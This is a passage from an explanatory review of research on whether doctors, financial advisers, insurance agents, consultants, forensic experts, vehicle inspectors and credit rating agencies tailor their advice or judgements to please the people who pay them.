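A fall of 20 percentile points would take a doctor from the 50th percentile to the 30th. The antibiotic result offers limited reassurance, because patients asked for antibiotics in only about 8% of visits, or roughly 107. If doctors refused those requests as often as others, there were only about 16 refusals, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Patients also reported whether the doctor had refused, and unhappy patients may be more likely to remember a refusal.

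Emergency department patients who got needless antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who did not. In *Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Conditions*, Pulia, Hesse and colleagues (2020) examined 613 visits to two departments in the American Midwest for conditions that antibiotics do not routinely help. They had expected patients who received antibiotics to be more satisfied, but 57% of them gave the visit the top score, against 64% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of a top score were 0.78 times as high with an antibiotic (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.14). The data are therefore consistent with a moderate fall or a small rise in satisfaction, but not with the large rise that some doctors imagine. How long patients waited to see someone mattered to their satisfaction.

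*Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations* reports a similar result for American veterans with respiratory infections. They scored their visits at 67.7 points when they received an antibiotic and 66.9 when they did not.

These results conflict less once patients' expectations are taken into account. Cziner, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes*, used questionnaires from 2,710 urgent-care visits. Among adults who had not thought they would need an antibiotic, getting one made no difference to satisfaction. Among those with moderate or high expectations, getting one raised satisfaction and going without lowered it. Cziner and colleagues asked about expectations only after the visit, when the doctor's decision might already have influenced the answer. Still, in the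 cough study too, only patients who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied without one.

The setting probably matters too. Someone who calls a telemedicine service about a cold may want little more than a prescription, and rates the doctor right after the call. Emergency patients get their survey later, and it covers the whole visit, including the wait.

So refusing a prescription can lower a doctor's ratings, mainly among patients who wanted it. Prescribing to everyone as a precaution does not raise ratings among the other patients, but doctors do not seem good at telling the two groups apart. In the cough study, doctors correctly judged whether a patient was satisfied in 89% of cases, but only because 95% of patients were satisfied. Allowing for that, their judgements were hardly better than chance.

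### Can doctors refuse without losing the patient's goodwill?

A telemedicine practice called Included Health trains its doctors and nurse practitioners in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) studied 47,695 patient-rated visits to the practice. All were for bronchitis, colds or similar infections, which the researchers thought should never be treated with antibiotics. Patients still got antibiotics in 15% of visits, far below the usual rate in telemedicine, and they gave five stars to more than 95% of all visits.

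| What the patient received | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another prescription, such as a cough suppressant or nasal spray | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues doubt that such small differences mean much, and they are probably right for the practice as a whole. But small gaps may matter to an employer that ranks doctors against one another when nearly all of them score above 90%. One-star ratings were rare, but doctors are likely to remember them, and patients who left with nothing were about 17 times as likely to give one as those who left with an antibiotic.

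In this study, each extra minute raised the odds of a five-star rating by about 3%, whereas an antibiotic multiplied them by 2.56. If both figures reflected cause and effect, a doctor who followed the usual advice to spend longer explaining would need about half an hour of extra conversation to make up for withholding the antibiotic (1.03³² ≈ 2.6). The average visit lasted nine minutes. What the doctor says may matter more than how long the conversation lasts. *Can Antibiotic Stewardship Be Achieved by Utilizing the Stewardship Through Educating Patients* reports that satisfaction depended more on whether patients received information and reassurance than on whether they received an antibiotic.

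Offering a different treatment seems to work better than extending the visit. The gap in five-star ratings was less than half as large for patients who got some other prescription. Prescribing a nasal spray is good care if it makes someone with a cold more comfortable, but if the spray does nothing, prescribing it is only a safer way to please the patient.

*Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network* describes another campaign against needless antibiotics. Average satisfaction among patients with respiratory conditions was 4.4 out of 5 before the campaign and 4.3 during it. Among those who went without an antibiotic, it was 4.2 in both periods. The campaign did not make refusals more popular, but it lowered overall ratings only slightly.

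Training may also explain why the Californian patients took some refusals better than others. An editor wrote in a note published with that study that it was "no coincidence" that refusing antibiotics and scans did not lower satisfaction, since campaigns against needless care had taught doctors how to refuse those requests. The editor thought doctors could learn to refuse other things too. The explanation is plausible, but so few patients asked for antibiotics that the antibiotic result may be due to chance.

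### Does paying for satisfaction make treatment worse?

Arrow observed in 1963, long before anyone surveyed patients about their satisfaction, that doctors gave in to them. Blaming the scores would therefore require evidence that doctors give worse care when their pay depends on patient satisfaction than when it does not.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites one study which found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for recent low back pain, although such scans seldom help. This is the most direct evidence against tying doctors' pay to satisfaction, but the study compares different doctors, who may have worked in different kinds of practice. Fear of lawsuits is another reason for doctors to order scans that patients do not need.

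*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that patients of primary care doctors who provide a lot of low-value care were not consistently more satisfied than other patients. Differences in ratings were tiny and went in both directions. The one notable difference was in whether appointments ran on time, which patients who received the most low-value care rated about 0.45 points lower on a 10-point scale. The researchers suggest that overstretched practices may order needless services because good care takes more thought and time, which would make haste the cause rather than a wish to please.

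However, the comparison averages over everything a doctor does for all their patients, so it could miss a doctor who gives in only to the few patients likely to complain. The studies of expectations suggest that the pressure comes from those patients.

Doctors with a financial incentive to raise satisfaction may also find harmless ways to do it. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives on Physicians' Effort and Patient Satisfaction* compared changes in satisfaction with and without such incentives, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison at a single point in time. Satisfaction rose by 2.8 points with the incentives, and the researchers attributed this partly to better communication and more care for patients' privacy. They thought their sample was too small, and higher satisfaction alone can't show whether prescribing got better or worse.

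### Do satisfied patients fare worse?

Fenton and colleagues made the most alarming claim about satisfaction scores. They used a national survey of 51,946 American adults and tracked deaths among 36,428 of them for an average of 3.9 years. Participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into one scale and divided people into four groups by score.

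The most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care the following year than the least satisfied, and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They were also more likely to be admitted to hospital. After adjustment for age, income, health and previous use of care, their risk of death was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors might be satisfying patients with unnecessary treatment, and that some of it was doing harm.

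Illness could also explain the link, because sicker patients may see more of their doctors, come to appreciate them and be more likely to die. But when Fenton and colleagues excluded people who had both poor health and at least three chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44%. That counts against this explanation, although the remaining patients may still have differed greatly in how ill they were.

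Xu, Buta and colleagues reanalysed the same data, and one of them, Hays, presents the figures. They separated deaths that medical care could have prevented (only 21%) from those it could not, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of unpreventable death and a 23% higher risk of preventable death, but only the first figure was statistically significant.

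The two figures are nearly equal, and the one for preventable deaths was not statistically significant largely because there were so few such deaths. The link's "disappearance" where treatment mattered therefore doesn't prove that bad treatment was not to blame. The similarity of the figures is more informative, because if satisfaction predicts preventable and unpreventable deaths equally well, some difference between the patients may explain both links. Even this is not conclusive, since needless care could have hastened some deaths that good care could not have prevented.

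Xu and colleagues found other weaknesses. More than half of the participants moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, so a single survey is weak evidence of the care someone received before dying several years later. People in the most satisfied group in both years had only a 9% higher risk of death than those who stayed in the least satisfied group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient predicted death, and doctors probably spend more time with people who are seriously ill.

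In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, the original team (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) studied a larger sample of 92,952 people surveyed between 2000 and 2015. They counted deaths within two years, which left less time for opinions to change. When they adjusted only for factors such as age, sex and income, satisfaction was not linked to death. When they also adjusted for self-reported health, the odds of dying were 57% higher in the most satisfied group than in the least satisfied. Also adjusting for smoking, chronic disease and use of care made almost no difference. The link appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

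Jerant and colleagues argue that hidden illness can't explain the result. If it did, adjusting for health should have weakened the link, but the link appeared only after that adjustment. They also point out that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the others.

But adjusting for patients' own reports of their health may have created the link between satisfaction and death. Some people give high marks to everything, including their doctors and their own health. Suppose two women both describe their health as "good", one because she is fairly well and the other because she is ill but cheerful. The cheerful one will probably rate her doctor more highly, and she is also more likely to die. Comparing people who report the same health would then make satisfaction look dangerous even if every doctor prescribed perfectly. The data aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but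 it would explain why the link appeared only after the adjustment.

Other research mostly finds the reverse. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review by Doyle and colleagues in which 77% of 55 studies linked better patient experience to safer and more effective care. Those studies are observational too, and patients may be satisfied because their treatment went well.

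The questions behind the mortality findings did not cover whether the doctor had granted a request, so a doctor who listens, explains and then refuses could score as highly as one who gives in. Even if the link between satisfaction and death is real, it is weak evidence about whether doctors harm patients by trying to please them.

### Medicare's pain questions

In 2016 the argument about satisfaction scores changed how the US government paid hospitals. The HCAHPS survey asked patients about their pain, and hospitals were scored on the share who said it was "always" well controlled. Amid an epidemic of opioid addiction, critics feared that hospitals were giving patients opioids to earn better scores. That April, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked Medicare to remove the questions, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*.

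Medicare agreed in November to stop counting the pain questions towards hospital payments from 2018. It wanted to remove "any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications", in words quoted by the American Society of Anesthesiologists. According to AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery*, there was little research at the time on whether the scores were connected to opioid prescribing.

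The limited research pointed to a small connection between hospitals' pain scores and opioid prescribing. Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) examined 623,957 hospital stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. On average, about 15% of patients began taking opioids within a week of leaving. That share was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals at the 75th percentile for pain scores than at those at the 25th. Even this small difference could matter, because 42% of those who filled an opioid prescription in the first week filled another more than 90 days after leaving. But opioids relieve pain, so hospitals that use more of them might have better pain scores even if every prescription were justified.

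A study published the following year found no connection. Lee and colleagues compared 47 hospitals in Michigan, using insurance claims for 31,481 surgical patients (the figure given by NEJM Journal Watch). In the nine hospitals that prescribed the most opioids, 69.1% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, against 69.5% in the nine that prescribed the least. All the patients had the same insurer, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Both studies also measured the opioids patients obtained after going home, whereas the survey asked about pain in hospital. A hospital could have given too many opioids on the ward to improve its scores without either study detecting it.

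Later, 43 Michigan hospitals adopted prescribing guidelines for nine common operations. OR Manager reports that the average prescription fell from 26 opioid pills to 18 within a year, while patients' ratings of their pain and satisfaction stayed the same. Even as prescriptions shrank, patients said they took only about half of the pills they received. These surgeons could have prescribed less all along without lowering satisfaction. But patients won't necessarily accept any limit on painkillers, since the family doctors in California got lower ratings when they refused requests for them. The Michigan patients still got pills, and most had some left over.

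## Why do financial advisers recommend poor investments?

Unlike doctors, who earn nothing from prescribing antibiotics, financial advisers often earn a share of whatever their clients buy. Many advisers sell mutual funds, which pool people's savings and invest them. Actively managed funds charge more than index funds because a manager picks the investments. According to *Costly Financial Advice*, nearly all academics think index funds are better for people who know little about investing. Advisers still tend to recommend active funds, and researchers disagree about whether advisers do so for the commission or because they believe in the funds.

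### How the money reaches the adviser

Suppose a Canadian saver puts $10,000 into a "back-end load" fund, the kind that held 64% of the average client's money in the records behind *Costly Financial Advice*. The saver pays the adviser nothing directly. The fund company typically pays a sales commission of 5%, or $500, then a smaller "trailing" commission for as long as the money stays in the fund. The adviser shares these payments with their firm. The fund company deducts its expenses from the fund's value every day, so the saver pays for the advice without getting a bill. A saver who sells early also owes the fund company a deferred sales charge, which usually starts at about 5% and falls to nothing after seven years.

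Yearly costs look small but compound. Suppose someone invests $100,000 for 20 years and the investments earn 6% a year before costs. The money grows at about 5% in a fund that charges 1% a year, and at about 4% in one that charges 2%:

fund charging 1%: $100,000 × 1.05²⁰ = $265,330

fund charging 2%: $100,000 × 1.04²⁰ = $219,112

The extra percentage point costs the saver $46,218, or 28% of what the cheaper fund would have earned. According to research cited by ideas42, advisers' conflicts of interest also cost savers about one percentage point of return a year on average, or $17 billion a year across the United States.

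### What undercover clients heard

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained mystery shoppers to advisers at banks, brokerages and advisory firms. Most of the advisers earned their money from sales. The researchers randomly varied the portfolio that each shopper described. Some shoppers said they had 30% of their money in a sector that had done well over the past year and wanted to find more like it. Others said they had 30% in their employer's shares, held a sensible mix of low-cost index funds, or had only cash and no particular plan.

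Advisers were most supportive of shoppers who were chasing returns. In figures from a 2025 presentation by Schoar, advisers were about 28 percentage points less likely to encourage putting more into index funds than to encourage return-chasing, and about 40 points more likely to discourage investing in index funds than to discourage return-chasing. They were also about 17 points less likely to encourage buying more of the employer's shares. Steering shoppers away from those shares was good advice that could also earn the advisers a fee.

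When advisers mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Even so, the shoppers, who had some training in finance, said after 70% of visits that they would go back to the adviser with their own money.

Sources differ on how many visits the study included. ideas42, which worked with the researchers, counts 284 between April and August 2008. Schoar's *Middle Class Economics Forum* (2015), a statement published by Democrats in Congress, mentions more than 250 around Boston. The 2025 presentation gives 456 in Boston and New York, probably including visits made after the original study. The difference hardly affects the findings. Advisers recommended index funds in 7.5% of visits on the earlier count and 10% on the later one, and active funds in about half of visits on both. But the comparisons between portfolios use only 204 visits, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

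The commission can explain why advisers argued with clients who held index funds and liked them, but the advisers may also have been honestly mistaken. An adviser who believes that skilled managers beat the market would approve of chasing last year's winners and find index funds disappointing. Schoar reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave less biased advice than brokers. This suggests that incentives matter, but the difference may also arise because people with different beliefs about investing choose different jobs.

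### Insurance agents who agreed with the customer

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) used mystery shoppers to test life insurance agents in India, with 229 visits in Ahmedabad and 594 in Chennai, according to the research organisation IFMR LEAD. The shoppers asked about term insurance, which pays out only if the buyer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and costs far more.

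In a 2013 version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues calculated what one insurer's customers gave up by buying whole life insurance instead of term cover. A whole life policy cost 15,140 rupees a year for ten years and paid 137,782 rupees at the end, or a little over 200,000 if the buyer died first. The same insurer sold term cover of 2,050,000 rupees for 3,409 rupees a year. A buyer who chose the term cover and put the other 11,731 rupees a year into government savings certificates at 8% would have 169,942 rupees after ten years. They would spend the same amount each year but have about ten times the cover and end up with 23% more money.

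Agents had a strong reason not to mention this. One bank that sold insurance capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for savings policies and 25% for term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 5,300 rupees on the whole life policy above and 850 on the term policy. In 60 pilot visits, shoppers described needs that term insurance would meet, but agents recommended it only 9% of the time.

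The main experiment tested whether agents also deferred to customers. The researchers randomly varied which policy suited the shopper and, separately, which one the shopper said they preferred. Whole life was the suitable choice for shoppers who said they had trouble committing to saving. Agents gave as much weight to the shopper's mistaken preference as to the shopper's needs, even when the suitable policy paid a higher commission.

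Anagol and colleagues think contradicting a customer may be a bad way to sell. An agent who corrects a customer might earn the larger commission, but might also lose the sale and earn nothing. Agents who avoid this risk by agreeing are pleasing the client, but they want the client's approval because it helps them earn a commission, so agents on a salary might be more willing to disagree.

Competition improved the advice here, whereas in Moore's weight-guessing experiment it made advisers more overconfident. Agents gave better advice when the shopper mentioned already talking to another agent. They gave worse advice to shoppers who seemed to know less about insurance.

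Some agents may have believed what they were saying. They often told shoppers that the premiums on a term policy would be "wasted" if the buyer lived, a common misunderstanding of insurance. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, note that a survey of 32 agents from the same Indian research suggested that the agents themselves misjudged the relative value of the two policies.

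### Advisers who follow their own advice

Advisers' own investments can show what they believe. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own savings just as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive active funds.

An earlier version of the paper (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) covers 4,733 advisers and 565,780 clients at three firms between 1999 and 2013. Clients bought funds that ranked, on average, in the 60th percentile for the previous year's returns, and advisers bought funds in the 63rd. Clients had 1.4% of their money in index funds, and advisers had 1.1%. After fees, advisers earned about three percentage points a year less than they should have for the risk they took, a shortfall similar to their clients'.

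Clients picked up their advisers' trading habits. When an adviser died, retired or resigned, clients who had to switch began to trade more like their new adviser's other clients. The choice of adviser therefore affected clients' returns. Clients of advisers whose own portfolios performed in the bottom tenth earned 1.2 percentage points a year less than clients of advisers in the top tenth.

After leaving the industry, advisers kept buying equally expensive active funds for themselves, even though they had no clients to persuade and presumably no longer received commissions on their own purchases. This suggests that they had not bought bad funds just to make their sales pitch more convincing, or because the commissions gave them a discount. The sales motive is also doubtful because clients could not see an adviser's account unless the adviser showed it to them, and advisers would have done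 better by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

*Costly Financial Advice*, a still earlier version from 2015, also found trades that served only the adviser. When the deferred sales charge on a fund expired, the client could sell without a penalty, and the adviser could earn a new commission by moving the money. Advisers responded by moving clients into new funds, almost always of the same style. The clients didn't need cash and their mix of investments barely changed, so it is hard to see what they gained.

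The 2015 version compared the two explanations by testing what predicted how much a client chased returns. Differences in advisers' pay explained only 0.4% of the variation between clients. Adding the advisers' own tendency to chase returns raised this to 11.2%, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

This comparison may understate the effect of commissions. The advisers all worked in a business that ran on commissions, so comparing those who earned more with those who earned less can't show what they would recommend, or come to believe, if nobody paid them to sell funds. Canadian financial firms also supported Previtero's research, although the finding that advisers lose their own money by following their own advice doesn't make those firms look good.

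### Conflict, client-pleasing or honest error?

The findings fit different explanations.

| Finding | Could conflicted loyalty explain it? | Could client-pleasing? | Could honest error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American advisers argued against index funds that clients already held | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indian agents backed a mistaken preference when correcting it would have paid more | No | Yes | No |
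| Canadian advisers chose the same kinds of funds for themselves, even after leaving | No | No | Yes |
| Canadian advisers moved clients to similar funds when sales charges expired | Yes | No | Hardly |

An agent who sincerely preferred one policy would have recommended it whatever the shopper said, so honest error does not explain the Indian result. The shoppers had also described their needs, so the agents had less reason to infer them from the stated preference.

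Studies of European banks provide more evidence that advisers may put the bank's interests ahead of the client's. Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Fecht, Hackethal and Karabulut, which found that German banks tended to sell ordinary customers shares from the banks' own holdings when those shares were hard to sell elsewhere, and that the shares then tended to do badly. Hoechle and colleagues found that trades suggested by advisers at a Swiss bank did worse than trades the same clients chose themselves, and made the bank more money. Comparing trades by the same client rules out the explanation that worse investors seek more advice.

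Poor recommendations can also come from mistaken beliefs and conflicts of interest together. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite work by Dvorak on firms that help other companies design retirement plans. The firms' plans for their own staff closely resembled the ones they designed for clients, which suggests that the firms believed in their own advice. But where the plans differed, the clients' funds were more expensive.

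Honest error is probably a large part of why advisers routinely prefer active funds, at least in Canada. If so, banning commissions would not immediately lead them to recommend index funds, but it would remove their incentive to move a client's money when a sales charge expires.

### Is expensive advice better than none?

All these studies compare advice with what a well-informed person would do. Reuter and Schoar argue that the harm to a client depends instead on what that client would have done without an adviser, and many people would have left their savings in cash.

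Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) defend costly advice with their "money doctors" model. In this model, investing in shares frightens people who know little about finance, and a trusted adviser reduces their anxiety, much as a doctor reassures a patient. The client then takes more risk and earns more on average. The adviser keeps part of the extra return as a fee, and both are better off as long as the fee isn't too high.

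In the earlier example, the saver in the fund charging 2% ended up with $219,112, about $46,000 less than in the cheaper fund. If the same saver had been too nervous to invest and had kept the money in cash earning 2% a year, they would have had only $148,595 (100,000 × 1.02²⁰), about $70,500 less than in the expensive fund. However, shares can fall, and nobody can promise a 6% return.

Some evidence supports the idea that trust helps people take risks. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in 2008, people in the American communities it hit hardest were more likely to move money from investment advisers into bank savings accounts. In a retirement plan at Oregon's public universities, Chalmers and Reuter compared employees who seemed equally likely to want a broker's help. Those who used a broker held more expensive funds and took much more market risk. If the market rose or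 fell by 10%, their portfolios moved about five percentage points more than the others' did.

The university plan later made the default for new employees a target-date fund, which mixes shares and bonds and shifts towards bonds as retirement approaches. The kinds of people who had previously wanted brokers tended to choose these funds, which carried about as much market risk as the brokers' portfolios and earned higher risk-adjusted returns after fees. A good default can therefore do some of what the adviser does in the model, at lower cost. But it doesn't give clients someone to call when the market crashes, and the comparison did not measure how much they valued that.

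The model leaves out conflicts of interest, but it still doesn't justify pleasing the client. In it, managers pander to clients with mistaken expectations, because those clients want help with the investments they already believe in. The model also doesn't justify advising mystery shoppers to give up their index funds, because those shoppers already had money in the market and didn't need anyone to give them the courage to invest it.

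## Do consultants and other hired experts say what the paying client wants?

Savers who take bad advice lose their own money, but a manager who hires a management consultant spends the organisation's money and may want a different answer from the one the organisation needs.

Suppose a chief executive has decided to close a factory and expects the board and the unions to object. She hires a well-known consultancy to review the company's operations. The consultants learn her view when they interview her, and they recommend closing the factory. She can now tell the board that independent experts agree with her. That makes the closure easier to carry out, which helps the company if closing the factory is a good idea. Otherwise, the consultants have pleased her but harmed the company that paid them.

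### Do consultants endorse decisions already taken?

Critics think consultants often say what the paying client wants. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) attributes this criticism to the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer, the historian Christopher McKenna, and Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who wrote a book attacking the industry. Andrew Sturdy, who studies consultants in English hospitals, has said that managers can use consultancy projects to "force through existing decisions", according to Managers in Partnership's *Management consultants make trusts less efficient, study finds*.

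In the summer of 2025, Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 70 academics who study management and productivity and 37 current or former consultants. They asked whether consultants mainly help managers push through tough decisions the managers already wanted to make, by reducing resistance and lending outside approval. They found that 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed. A consultant who agrees that clients want outside approval isn't necessarily admitting to approving bad plans.

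Some of the consultants defended the practice. One said that clients use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and to "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders". Another said that consultants' recommendations are often familiar to someone on the staff, and that it helps to put them clearly to the people who can act on them. On this view, a report that contains nothing new can still be useful if it passes on a good idea from an engineer whom nobody senior had listened to, though it is less useful if the idea came from the chief executive.

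These are all opinions. To measure how often consultants defer to managers, researchers would need to compare what the managers wanted beforehand with what the consultants recommended. Consultancies rarely disclose even their clients' names, so researchers have instead measured how organisations fare after hiring consultants, which is easier.

### Do organisations do better after hiring consultants?

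Bijnens and colleagues used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023 to identify the clients of ten large strategy consultancies. They found firms whose spending on consultants suddenly jumped, typically by about €600,000, or 3% of the wage bill, and compared them with similar firms that hired none. Over the next five years, output per worker (measured as value added) was 3.6% higher on average at the firms that hired consultants, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 7%. Average wages rose by 2.7%, which is evidence against another common charge, that consultants help owners and managers take money from workers. Profit margins did not clearly change.

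The firms chose when to hire consultants, and some may have been planning changes that would have raised productivity anyway. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may partly reflect this.

Results from English hospitals are less favourable. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, covers four years of data from 120 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants. Trusts that spent more tended to be less efficient, though a minority improved. The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* adds that consultants had no significant effect on patients' ratings of their experience.

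Warwick Business School estimated that the lost efficiency cost the average trust only about £10,600 a year, excluding the consultants' fees, which were more than 100 times as large. If the estimate is right, consultants made little difference to how efficiently the hospitals ran.

Struggling hospitals may simply hire more consultants. The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* reports that the researchers checked for this and did not think it explained the result, but they could not rule it out by assigning consultants to hospitals at random. They also do not know why the money did so little good. The consultants may not have understood the NHS, or managers may have failed to act on "even the good advice", as the researchers put it in a summary for the journal *Policy & Politics*.

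A later paper by the same team, described in a PolicyBristol briefing (2021), found that trusts that had used consultants more in the past went on to use them more, despite no gain in efficiency. These trusts seem either to have been rewarding something other than good work with repeat business, or to have been unable to judge whether the work was good.

Neither the Belgian nor the English research shows whether consultants said what they believed. Productivity could rise because a consultancy approved a sound plan without much thought, and a hospital could waste money on candid advice it ignored.

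### Forensic experts who favour the side that hires them

Courts provide better evidence on whether experts favour their clients. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often assess offenders for one side in a case, but their professional codes require impartiality. In real trials, experts hired by the prosecution tend to judge the same offender more dangerous than experts hired by the defence do. Lawyers may be choosing experts who already agree with them, or the experts may be adjusting their opinions to suit the side that hired them.

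Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations by deceiving 108 experts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two tests of how dangerous an offender is, in return for some paid work a few weeks later. When the experts came back, a lawyer spent about 15 minutes telling each of them about a large legal case. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The experts then scored the same offenders' files for $100 each.

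One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist, which runs from 0 to 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person are within two points 92% of the time. When Murrie and colleagues paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Offenders who score 30 or more are usually considered especially dangerous, so a six-point gap could matter a great deal.

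The difference between the two sides was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

The experts earned the same fee whatever score they gave, though some may have hoped for more work. Most seem to have been sincere. When the researchers sent them the results, older experts thought younger ones were most at risk of bias, younger experts thought older ones were, and those in the public sector thought private practitioners were. A short talk with a lawyer seems to have been enough to shift their honest opinions. A rule against knowingly slanting an opinion would do little to prevent bias in experts who think they are being objective.

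Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each was randomly told that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's side. A structured method of comparing explanations did not reduce this tendency. More than half of the participants were students, and all took part online for a small voucher, so they may have felt less loyalty to their side than an expert who has met the lawyer.

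In real cases, experts' choice of which side to work for probably adds to the bias. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would work only for the prosecution. Because 68% would accept work from either side or from the court, experts' choices can explain only part of the disagreement in court.

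### When other people rely on the expert

A lawyer deciding whether to accept a plea bargain needs the expert's real opinion, because a flattering one could harm the client. When an expert testifies before a jury, the lawyer wants a helpful opinion, and other people suffer if it is wrong. The private opinion is counsel, meant for the client's own use, while the testimony works more like a certificate, a judgement that one party pays for and others rely on. A consultant's report can be both if it advises the chief executive and also reassures the board.

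Clients who are better at recognising bad advice will avoid it because it harms them, but a client who can recognise an inaccurate certificate may seek one out.

Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, but a false pass harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. In New York State, private stations carry out the tests at a fixed price, and most of them also sell repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, so an honest inspector risked losing repair business as well as future tests.

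Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. The average pass rate was 93%, so about 7,000 of every 100,000 cars would normally fail. With one more rival nearby, about 90 of those would pass.

The effect was small, but it appeared where cheating would be easiest and most useful. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, which must then repeat its checks as the car is driven. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two of these checks unfinished, but newer cars with only one, so this trick was easier to use on the older cars. Each rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and made almost no difference for the newer ones. Rivals had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's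 vehicles and had no customers to lose. Because stations choose where to open, Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area. In data on 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the share of cars passing the whole inspection at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points after the government let in a new competitor. The pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitors rose by about 20%, though extra traffic may explain part of that increase, because the government mostly added competitors where the number of cars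 was growing.

Most of the change came when a station that had been the only one in its area got its first rival. This could explain why the effect in New York was so small. Where drivers already have several stations to choose from, many may already be lenient, so one more would make little difference. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, and found almost no effect, although other evidence suggested cheating there.

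Chilean stations also became more lenient about safety faults such as bad brakes, but the researchers found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. If so, a station can give a driver honest advice along with a false certificate. Drivers have more reason to want the truth about their brakes than about their exhaust. However, accidents have so many causes that the study could have missed a small increase.

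### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. A better rating lets the borrower borrow more cheaply, so the borrower has reason to prefer a generous rating to an accurate one.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings on company bonds rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch's share grew more with those where it grew less. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less informative. Companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three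 years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Defaults do not appear to have been harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well there as in other industries, so ratings should have been able to do the same. Becker and Milbourn also found no sign that Fitch had grown faster where companies were borrowing more.

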